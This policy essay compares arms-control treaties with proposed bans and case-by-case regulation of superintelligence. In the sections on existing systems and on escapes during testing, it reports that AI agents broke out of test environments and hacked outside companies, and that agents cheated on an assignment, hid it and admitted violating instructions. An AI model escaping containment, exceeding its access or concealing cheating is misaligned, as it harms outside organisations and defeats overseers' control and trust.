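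The United States made no such promise. Within days, its navy had begun putting more missiles on some submarines, according to Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026). The air force said it was ready to add warheads to its 400 land-based missiles, which carry one each, and to make more B-52 bombers able to carry nuclear weapons again if ordered. Under the treaty, the navy had closed four of the 24 launch tubes on each of its 14 missile submarines. Reopening and filling them all would add 56 missiles. Il Giornale's *Gli Usa rialzano lo scudo atomico* gives a maximum of eight warheads per missile, so this could add up to 448 warheads, over a quarter of the old limit.

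Diplomacy has not produced a replacement. American officials met Russian and then Chinese officials in Geneva in late February, but in August the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that Russia and the United States were not discussing the subject. In November Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and promised to discuss nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Trump wants China in any new treaty, while China wants the other two to make deep cuts first. China has just over 600 warheads and the others have more than 5,000 each, according to estimates in Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control On Agenda*. China's missiles had also helped to undermine the INF Treaty, so a third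 country's arsenal has complicated both the ban and the limits.

New START restrained Russia less than it may seem. When the treaty took effect in 2011, Russia declared 1,537 warheads on 521 missiles and bombers, already below both limits. The United States declared 1,800 warheads on 882 and had to make cuts.

### Five countries with permission

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 bans nuclear weapons for all members except the five countries that had tested one before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. The other members promise never to make or acquire them and accept international inspections of their nuclear materials. In return, members may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and the five promise to negotiate towards disarmament, though the treaty sets no deadline.

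In 1963 President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. Today nine do. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Iraq and Libya ran secret weapons programmes as members. Inspectors visited Iraq regularly but checked only the materials it had declared, and they discovered the extent of the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. The countries that monitor the treaty then agreed on more intrusive inspections, which many members have accepted.

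The exemption made the treaty possible, because none of the five would have given up its weapons in 1968. It also gave them a legal status that other countries resent, as critics of partial rules would expect. Other governments, frustrated by the slow pace of disarmament, wrote the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in 2017. It bans developing, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons, and hosting another country's, according to the United Nations' *States Parties to Treaty on Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons to Hold Third Meeting*.

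Seventy-five countries have joined the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, and none of them has any. WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* reports that all nine nuclear-armed countries boycotted the treaty's first review conference, which ended on 4 December 2026. Melissa Parke, who heads the campaign behind the treaty, said the conference had still influenced those countries, citing a new British inquiry into the treatment of nuclear test veterans and a French law that widened compensation for test victims. These measures may help people harmed by the tests, but they don't affect the number of weapons.

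South Africa presided over the conference. It is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up, but it dismantled its six bombs before it joined either treaty.

### Complete bans and partial rules

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth (2022) looked for patterns across a much wider set of cases, from ancient prohibitions on poison to New START. They count an agreement as successful if governments actually showed restraint, and they group the possible explanations under desirability and feasibility. Desirability weighs a weapon's military value against how horrible or destabilizing people think it is. Feasibility covers whether the rule is clear, whether armies can obey it, whether others can verify compliance, and how many countries must agree.

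Some researchers have found that complete bans have usually done better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. Between the world wars, for example, governments agreed that a submarine must not sink a merchant ship until the people aboard were safe. A submarine that surfaced to do this was an easy target and had no room for passengers, so crews soon stopped following the rule. Forces can also easily break such rules by accident. Early in the Second World War, Germany and Britain both avoided bombing each other's cities, but in August 1940 German aircraft bombed central London by mistake, Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and the restraint collapsed.

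These cases don't settle whether a ban holds better than a numerical limit such as New START's 1,550 deployed warheads. The rules on submarines and bombers governed how armed forces could fight, while New START limited what they could own in peacetime. Scharre and Lamberth treat the American and Soviet arms treaties as exceptions, which could be complicated because only two countries had to agree and neither was fighting the other. They also classify the landmine and cluster munition treaties as complete bans, but acknowledge that the drafters wrote the complicated exceptions into the definitions.

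Their test of success can be too harsh on early rules. The 1899 ban on dropping explosives from balloons lapsed, but in 1907 governments agreed not to bomb undefended towns from the air. In 1923 lawyers expanded this rule into a detailed code, which no government ratified. Forty years later a Japanese court treated the code as customary law when it judged the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but by then bombing had already killed hundreds of thousands of civilians.

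Whether a state has signed a treaty seems to matter less than what the other side does. Lamberth and Scharre cite a study by James Morrow of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that when one side broke the laws of war, the other almost always did too. Russia's conditional promise to stay within New START's limits relies on the same kind of reciprocity, without a treaty.

### Would they have held back anyway?

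All these comparisons have a selection problem. Governments choose which treaties to join, and they prefer to ban weapons they don't want, so a ban may last for decades only because its members never wanted to break it. Suppose 100 countries consider a ban. Eighty have no interest in the weapon and join. Twenty want it and stay out, and ten of those build it. Afterwards no member has the weapon and half of the non-members do, even though the treaty changed nobody's behaviour. The 2017 treaty comes close to this example.

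Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for selection in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), a statistical study of the NPT. They used countries' records with other agreements to estimate how inclined each one was to join, and allowed for this when comparing members with non-members. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is better evidence than a simple count, but a government that generally likes treaties may still want a bomb if it has a dangerous neighbour. American pressure and promises of protection also kept some members from building one, and it is hard to separate their effects from the treaty's.

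A cleaner test would compare countries that want a weapon equally, when a ban binds only some of them. Researchers could also compare two similar weapons when a rule covers only one, or watch what a country does when a rule ends. The INF Treaty offers a rough version of each:

- China, which the treaty did not bind, built many ground-launched missiles in the forbidden range. Russia said openly that it wanted the same freedom, but for years it went without.
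- The United States and Russia gave up these missiles on land while keeping cruise missiles of similar range on ships, submarines and aircraft, which the treaty allowed.
- The United States tested a forbidden type of missile within three weeks of leaving.

These comparisons are imperfect. China had a weaker navy and air force than the superpowers, so it needed land-based missiles more. The missiles at sea made the ban easier to obey. Still, the comparisons are stronger evidence that the treaty restrained somebody than its 31-year duration is. The treaty seems to have restrained Russia, but only temporarily.

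Selection explains more in the case of the United States in 1987. Anderson and Nelson quote an American defence official who helped plan the missiles for Europe and never heard anyone mention a target more specific than "Soviet territory". The United States spent $10 billion on the missiles mainly to reassure its allies, and could give them up once the Soviet missiles had gone.

The American navy began loading more missiles almost immediately after New START expired, which suggests that the treaty's numerical limit had been restraining it.

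### What lasting agreements have in common

Neither bans on whole classes of weapons nor numerical limits have a clearly better record. Bans made violations easier to prove, but Russia broke the INF Treaty's ban on a class of missiles once it wanted those missiles badly enough. Other features of an agreement seem to matter more than whether it sets a ban or a limit.

| | Did members want the weapon? | How could others detect a breach? | How many countries could make it? | Result |
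|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty | Not much in 1987; Russia did later | Inspections until 2001, then intelligence | Few in 1987, more by 2017 | Held for about 20 years before Russia broke it |
| New START | Yes, but both could accept the limits | Inspections until 2020, plus satellites | Few | Expired on schedule |
| NPT | Most did not | International inspections | Dozens, with enough effort | Four more nuclear-armed countries |
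| 2017 treaty | No | Mainly inspections under the NPT | Few of its members | No nuclear-armed members |

Low military value is the most common feature of successful bans, but selection effects also make it the hardest to interpret. A weapon's value also depends on who else has it. Britain refused to join the 1899 balloon ban but supported renewing it in 1907 because it feared that air power would threaten its naval supremacy. France, Germany and Italy, which had made progress in aviation, opposed renewal. Countries can therefore support banning a powerful weapon when they expect their rivals to benefit more from it.

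Visible violations and verification help governments that would comply if they could be sure that others did, which describes the superpowers of the late 1980s fairly well. Russia after 2007 doesn't fit that description, because it continued its violations after being caught. Inspections can also end before the treaty does, as they did under both American-Russian agreements, and verification then depends on the quality of each side's intelligence.

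A treaty is easier to negotiate when few countries produce the weapon, but more countries can start producing it while the treaty is in force. The INF Treaty could hold with two members only as long as those two had most of the world's intermediate-range missiles, and it gave them no way to stop other countries from building more.

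## What would a ban on superintelligence prohibit?

The treaties on missiles and mines covered existing weapons, but nobody has built a superintelligence, so people who want to ban it have to decide whether to forbid the finished system, the abilities that might lead to it, or the computing needed to train it. The main proposals differ on this, and the strictest training limit among them is a thousand times lower than the loosest.

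### From one sentence to a draft treaty

The one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. A preamble describes superintelligence as AI that could significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. A draft of the data center bill that Sen. Bernie Sanders introduced in March 2026 (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) quotes the demand and names the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the statement's supporters.

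This prohibition is a moratorium, because it would end if certain conditions were met. The statement does not specify who would decide whether scientists agree, or how many dissenters would prevent a consensus. A treaty would have to include these details, which an open letter can omit.

In November 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, published a draft treaty. It would limit training, so that no one has to judge whether a system is superintelligent. The United States and China would lead a coalition whose members forbid any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers could use no more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further. Smaller runs, down to 10²² FLOP, would be legal but monitored.

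Inspectors would enforce the MIRI limits by tracking chips. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, a common AI chip, would have to be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s running at typical efficiency would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a developer who stayed below the declaration limit could make little progress in secret. The draft would let people keep using existing AI systems, but it would prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. That rule is a response to the way compute thresholds steadily become less effective, but it raises Reynolds's worry about governments suppressing knowledge again.

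ControlAI, the campaign group that Leahy and Alfour write for, would ban superintelligence by name and regulate what leads to it. Its 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*, aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. The plan would prohibit AI systems that improve other AI systems or that can break out of the environment their developers run them in. Other powerful models would need a licence.

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, argues that the danger comes from systems that are highly autonomous, highly general and highly intelligent all at once. He would encourage a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, because it is very capable but neither general nor autonomous. He would prohibit systems with all three qualities by limiting computation to 10²⁷ FLOP for training and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running a system. The second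 limit, roughly what 100,000 H100 chips can do at full speed, restricts developers who get around a training limit by letting a model reason for longer.

These limits are far apart. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train and would be legal under all of them. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, from late 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴, so MIRI's treaty would have prohibited it. Aguirre's limit would probably have allowed every model that existed when he proposed it. MIRI wants to hold AI at roughly its level of several years ago because its researchers doubt anyone can tell how close current methods are to something dangerous. Aguirre leaves more room for useful systems, so he relies more on licensing and liability for those below his limit.

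### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

A bill from Sanders and Casar combines a permanent ban with a temporary one. It would prohibit anyone from developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing superintelligence, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. It would also immediately pause work on "advanced" AI, which the House version generally defines as a system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. The head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust that threshold every year. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that during the pause nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy one that was not already public.

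Fine-tuning means giving a finished model further training for a particular purpose. Read literally, the pause would stop a company from fine-tuning a released model to remove a dangerous fault, unless the law made an exception for repairs.

The pause would end once the department was fully staffed and had issued clear rules, as Stan (2026) explains in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. That could take a while. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, but the Senate did not confirm its first director until July 2013. The length of the pause would also depend partly on the president. One who disliked it could end it sooner by quickly filling the department with people who would write lenient rules, while one who liked it could prolong it by leaving posts empty.

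Afterwards, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. It would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, alter it or disable it. So the bill would ban superintelligence outright but regulate most advanced AI case by case.

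The bill also names abilities that it treats as precursors of superintelligence, including helping people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. Reports differ on what would happen if a system had one of these abilities. Roll Call describes a ban on such systems, whereas Stan describes a system's ability to change its own functions as a warning sign to watch for. The difference matters because researchers have already caught existing models deceiving people in tests. A ban on every system that can deceive would cover much of the current industry, and officials would have little need for a separate definition of superintelligence.

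Of the abilities the bill targets, Casar has most emphasized "recursive self-improvement", in which AI models build better versions of themselves without human input (Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*). Programmers at AI companies already use models to write code for the next model, so regulators would have to decide how much human involvement is enough to keep such work outside the ban.

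The penalties are unusually severe for a law about software. Some company decision-makers, and individuals working outside a company, could go to prison for up to 20 years if they recklessly broke the law. Others could be banned from the industry for ten years. Companies could forfeit intellectual property and other assets, or face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which would force them to dissolve and permanently stop doing business, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

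Sanders introduced the bill in the Senate on 23 September 2026 as S. 5493, Casar introduced it in the House the next day as H.R. 10538, and both went to committee. Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections, and Representative Yassamin Ansari, an original sponsor, called on the party to take up the pause and the ban on its first day in control. Landes notes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that voters also approved about 33 local measures restricting data centers, but mostly because of electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. Those votes are poor evidence of support for banning superintelligence.

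Both versions will lapse when this Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them under the new majority. President Trump could still veto a bill that passed, and he has strongly signaled that he would. He told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence", though he seemed to be using the word as a new name for AI in general. His Executive Order 14409 rules out requiring companies to get a license before they release new models.

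| Proposal | Main prohibition | Who would check | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Developing superintelligence | Not specified | Scientific consensus and public support |
| MIRI draft treaty | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and some research | International inspectors who track chips | A judgement that development can proceed safely |
| ControlAI | Superintelligence and some of its precursors | National regulators and an international body | Planned to last 20 years |
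| Aguirre | Systems that are autonomous, general and highly intelligent, with a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP | Regulators who account for computing power | Proof that people can control such systems |
| Sanders-Casar bill | Superintelligence permanently, and new work above 10²⁵ operations temporarily | A new federal department | For the ban, only another law; for the pause, staff and rules |

### "Match or exceed"

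The sponsors narrowed their definition of superintelligence during September. The definition in their 3 September summary covered any system with abilities that "match or exceed" those of humans across "a broad range" of domains or tasks. By 23 September, it covered an AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains", according to the press release reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

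Suppose an evaluator divides human thinking into 100 domains, and a model beats people in 40, equals them in 20 and does worse in 40. The earlier definition covers this model because it matches or exceeds people in 60 domains, which is surely a broad range. The later definition does not, because the model exceeds people in only 40 domains, which is not most of them. The earlier wording came close to prohibiting artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as a person. The later wording is closer to what people usually mean by superintelligence.

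Both versions leave open which humans the AI should be compared with. A model might beat the average adult at medicine, law and chess but lose to a good specialist in each. Leading models may already qualify if the comparison is with the average adult, but the bar is far higher if it is with the best human in every field. The result could also depend on how the evaluator divides the domains, for example by counting algebra and geometry separately but treating everything people do with their colleagues as one domain. The Statement's preamble is clearer because its threshold is outperforming *all* humans on *essentially all* cognitive tasks.

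The summary of 3 September also covered systems that somebody could "easily" modify to reach the forbidden level. The later press release omits this wording. Without it, a company could build a system just below that level and leave the last step to its customers. The wording also makes a developer answerable for modifications that nobody has tried yet.

Under the definition's alternative test, a system counts as superintelligence if it can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. A system could meet this test without being better than people at most things. For example, one that was brilliant at designing viruses but mediocre at everything else might qualify.

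### What the definitions make of an existing system

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes more than a thousand AI agents that looked for the answers to an assignment, tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their instructions. OpenAI later said the system had also accessed four other public services.

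OpenAI does not publish how much computing it uses for training. Outside researchers estimate that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2022, and a leading model in 2026 almost certainly used more. Assuming the models involved in the Hugging Face attack also used more, the proposals would treat them as follows.

| Test | Would it cover these models? |
|---|---|
| Statement: outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | No |
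| Bill, 3 September: matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of tasks | Arguably yes |
| Bill, 23 September: exceeds humans across most domains | Depends on which humans and how somebody counts domains |
| Bill: able to destroy or disempower humanity | No evidence that they could |
| Bill: precursor abilities, such as deceiving humans | Yes |
| Bill's pause: 10²⁵ operations | Almost certainly |
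| MIRI: 10²⁴ FLOP | Almost certainly |
| ControlAI: able to break out of its environment | Yes |
| Aguirre: autonomous, general and highly intelligent | Close, with room for argument |
| Aguirre: 10²⁷ FLOP | Unknown |

An official could most confidently apply the tests about training and specific behaviour, but none of these measures superintelligence. The tests that do describe superintelligence either give an easy "no" or lead to disagreement. ControlAI's rule on breaking out gives a clear answer in this case because a break-out had already happened. Before July, somebody would have had to predict the break-out.

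### Eight kilograms of plutonium

Katalina Hernandez, who writes about AI law, has argued that a ban would apply too late if it defined superintelligence by the catastrophe it could cause. If the term means a system that could wipe out or overpower humanity, there will be no conclusive evidence that somebody has built one until the disaster happens. She wants the law to name precursors that can be measured before then, as nuclear rules do. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear materials, treats eight kilograms of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which it cannot rule out that somebody could make a bomb.

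The comparison supports her case, but the IAEA uses a significant quantity to decide how closely and how often to inspect, not as a legal limit. Countries may own tonnes of plutonium as long as inspectors can account for it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty prohibits the bomb and puts the plutonium under inspection. An AI law modelled on this approach would be closer to ControlAI's combination of a broad ban and regulated precursors than to MIRI's flat prohibition on large training runs.

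Even the IAEA's figure is disputed. The Nagasaki bomb contained only about six kilograms of plutonium, and the IAEA's figure is higher because it allows for material lost in manufacturing. Critics have argued since the 1990s that a skilled country needs far less. There is a physical minimum, because a small enough piece of plutonium will not sustain a chain reaction however it is designed, but nobody has found an equivalent minimum for the computing power needed to build superintelligence.

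TsviBT, a pseudonymous researcher who writes about the dangers of AI, asks whether a fuzzy definition would make a ban unworkable, since the law often uses such definitions. Courts decide every day whether a driver was careless or a killing was intentional, and most cases are easy because they are far from the border. A company that spends billions of dollars on a project it describes to investors as superintelligence would have difficulty claiming it did not know the ban applied.

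The Chemical Weapons Convention also supports TsviBT's point, since its purpose test is fuzzy too. But its inspectors can fall back on the treaty's schedules, which list specific chemicals, and a chemist can identify the substance in a barrel.

Vagueness is a bigger problem when a ban carries prison sentences, at least in the United States, where the Constitution requires criminal laws to give fair notice of what they forbid. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a clause that lengthened sentences for people previously convicted of crimes involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury". The clause required judges to imagine a typical version of each crime and estimate its risk. The Court added that it generally did not object to laws that apply a test such as "substantial risk" to what someone actually did.

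By that reasoning, prosecutors would have a stronger case once a system is finished and experts can examine it. But the sponsors want to stop development before that point. They could reduce this difficulty by making the prison terms depend on plain facts, such as training above the limit without a charter, and using the broad definition only to decide which systems the department must refuse or destroy.

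A vague rule with a severe penalty can also make careful people stay well away from anything it might prohibit. Supporters of a ban may welcome this, since it creates a safety margin without anyone having to calculate one. But the developers most confident that their systems are harmless would leave the smallest margin, including some who are mistaken.

### What researchers told interviewers about red lines

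Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The interviews took place in August and September 2025, with researchers from universities and from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees were split over whether governments should set red lines to prevent it, but almost all favoured requiring companies to be more open.

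A prohibition tends to match the feared risk less closely as it becomes more precise. "AI must not take over AI research" describes the fear, but nobody can measure it. "AI must not write more than 90% of a company's code" is measurable, but a company could exceed that limit with harmless routine code, or stay below it while a model made all the important discoveries. The INF Treaty's numbers were also arbitrary, but they were more closely tied to their purpose because a missile's range determines which cities it can reach.

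Seventeen of the researchers also expected companies or governments to increasingly keep their most advanced coding and research systems to themselves. If they are right, a ban on release would not cover the systems that matter most. The Sanders-Casar bill and the MIRI draft both avoid this problem by restricting development, but this would require inspectors inside the companies.

The study interviewed a small number of people chosen for their prominence, so its results don't show what the profession as a whole thinks. The interviews also took place before the hacking incidents of 2026. Some AI company employees have since publicly supported a ban. The Los Angeles Times quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, among the Sanders-Casar bill's supporters. Scholz, who was not speaking for the company, expects the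 current path to end in an "existential catastrophe".

### Banning something that does not exist

Many people object that superintelligence is hypothetical, so legislators would have to guess what to prohibit. A law written now might describe the wrong thing, and there would be nobody to enforce it against.

Supporters reply that if a superintelligence could prevent its own removal, a ban has to come before one is built. The blinding laser protocol is a precedent, but only a modestly encouraging one, because armies gave up little by accepting it. AI companies, by contrast, are investing hundreds of billions of dollars, and several openly aim for superintelligence.

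The better reply is that the precursors do exist. Officials can already find chips, large training runs and models that escape from tests. But this reply changes what the ban covers. Legislators would have to justify rules on precursors by the dangers of systems that people already use, or by a forecast of where those systems lead. The July incident supports the first justification, because a leading company lost control of a model during a test. That is a reason for stricter containment whether or not superintelligence is possible.

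### Rivals who carry on

Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was well ahead of China. If he is right, an American ban would let another country win. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement.

Sanders has urged Trump to negotiate limits with Xi Jinping, and the bill would make it American policy to seek a worldwide ban and to use export controls against anyone building superintelligence elsewhere. Supporters also argue that a country would gain nothing by building superintelligence first, because if it can't control the system, it loses along with everyone else. As in Myerson's game, a shared ban would then depend on whether both governments believed this.

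The objection is much stronger against the Sanders-Casar pause than against the MIRI treaty. The pause would start at once and bind only the United States. Suppose American companies are a year ahead and the department takes three years to become fully staffed. Chinese companies would then have two years to pull ahead, unless a shortage of chips or an agreement held them back. MIRI's limits would apply to both countries from the start. Its draft also provides for action against outsiders who try to build superintelligence, because a ban covering only two countries would otherwise have the same weakness as the INF Treaty.

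But a mutual treaty needs China's consent and a way to check compliance, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for it does not yet exist. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with China, asked in September for a more limited agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards". Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, also wants an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi. He praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but did not endorse their ban, and said a "more measured approach" was necessary.

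### Medicines that arrive late or never

The technology policy institute ITIF (2026) called the proposed ban "a profound mistake". Its president, Daniel Castro, argued that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs and scientific research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. He was responding to the announcement of 3 September, before the sponsors had released the full text.

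Casar replied to such criticism that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs too. Aguirre goes further, arguing that people can get most of what they want from powerful tools that lack autonomy or generality. His best example is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the structures of proteins and can do little else. Its creators shared a Nobel Prize in 2024.

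AlphaFold shows that a narrow system can be very useful, but a single example doesn't show how many other benefits require a general system. Castro's argument is stronger against the pause than against the permanent ban. Because the pause forbids fine-tuning, a hospital could use a leading general model as it is but would have to wait to adapt it to read scans. A company could still train a specialized medical model from scratch if it used fewer than 10²⁵ operations, and AlphaFold needed far fewer than that.

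The permanent ban would deprive people of nothing until somebody was able to build a superintelligence. After that, it might deprive them of very large benefits if the system would have been safe. The Statement's version would let people gain most of those benefits once scientists and the public agreed. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, Congress would have to repeal the ban, and patients who might have benefited from a cure would have to persuade legislators to trust a system that nobody could legally have built and tested.

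## What would case-by-case regulation of AI do instead?

Regulators would let companies build more capable systems and decide what to allow as evidence about those systems came in. Some governments already do part of this. The European Union's AI Act puts duties on companies that develop general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks, and California and New York have passed narrower laws. None of these laws requires developers to get permission before training or releasing a model, so they are looser than the charters in the Sanders-Casar bill, which combines a ban with a new agency.

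### From a training run to a fine

The AI Act sets out what happens when a company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and wants to sell access to it in Europe.

1. Identification: the Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP carries "systemic risk", so the company has to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive. It can try to show that its model is an exception.
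2. Testing: the company must test the model adversarially, which means trying to make it do harm. The Act lets it run these tests itself.
3. Safeguards: the company must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control and cyberattacks among the dangers. The company must also protect the model against theft.
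4. Reporting: it must tell the Commission's AI Office about serious incidents "without undue delay". The Act does not give a number of days.
5. Enforcement: the AI Office prefers to begin with informal talks, according to the European Commission. It can then demand information, test the model, order changes, have the model withdrawn, or fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue.

The threshold is a bright line, but crossing it only starts the supervision. Whether the company has done enough depends on a standard. A voluntary code that accompanies the Act asks developers to model risks with "state of the art" methods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the code does not define these methods and that experts do not agree on what they are.

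The Commission also can't refuse a model before its release, the way a drug regulator can refuse a medicine. Withdrawing a model afterwards works only if it runs on the company's own computers, because people who have downloaded a model keep their copies.

### Bans inside the AI Act

Article 5 of the Act prohibits some uses of AI outright, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and collecting images of faces from the internet to build facial recognition databases (Randolph and Rotenberg, *The AI Red Line Challenge*, 2024). A new prohibition took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, and breaches carry the Act's highest fines (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026).

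So the Act bans an app that undresses people in photographs but only regulates a model that might help somebody make a biological weapon. The weapon could do far more harm, but the model might also help to design a vaccine, whereas the app has hardly any legitimate use.

Even these bans leave room for judgement. Employers may use emotion recognition for medical or safety reasons, for example. The Commission is also still taking comments on how to interpret the ban on sexual images. The deadline is 8 January 2027, more than a month after the ban began to apply.

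Legislators have postponed other parts of the Act. Rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software used in hiring, were due to apply in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, delayed them to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into certain products (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). EU governments adopted the change on 29 June 2026, less than five weeks before the original deadline (Digital Policy Alert, *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*).

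The duties on general-purpose models stayed on schedule. They began in August 2025, and the AI Office could enforce them from 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025).

### Escapes during testing

The AI Office used its new powers within a month, sending requests for information to more than 30 companies in late August (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Many of the requests concerned copyright and training data. In others, the Office asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor a model once people are using it, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

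The hardest cases so far come from companies' own tests. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during a test, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. In September, Google said a Gemini model had accessed three real companies' systems in a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

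The European Commission plans to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI in December or January, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Publicly, the Commission says only that it has requested information and is assessing the replies.

Case-by-case regulation under the AI Act will have to deal with the Act's general exemption for research, testing and development before a system goes on the market. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, say this leaves Europeans "unprotected". The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* quotes the Commission's reply that it can enforce the law "starting from the testing phase" if a developer loses control of a model and this affects the EU's internal market.

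If courts accept that reading, the Act covers the stage that most worries supporters of a ban, but the Commission would still step in after the loss of control.

The AI Office also has limited resources. In June, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The EU had to wait months to test Anthropic's Mythos model after American export control orders. A regulator with a legal right to inspect a model may therefore still depend on another government for access.

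### California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks, report on each new model they release, and notify the state of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

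An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have gone further by requiring developers to take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. SB 53 instead lets each large developer write its own safety rules and requires the developer to follow them.

That can lead to arguments about what a company promised. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI said it interpreted the framework as requiring those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods.

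New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after she and legislators agreed to amendments that dropped this rule and brought the law closer to California's.

| Rule | Main requirement | Maximum fine | Applies from |
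|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | Do not sell or use the prohibited systems | €35 million or 7% of revenue | February 2025; sexual images from December 2026 |
| AI Act, models with systemic risk | Test, reduce risks, report incidents | €15 million or 3% of revenue | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
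| RAISE Act | Much the same, with incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |

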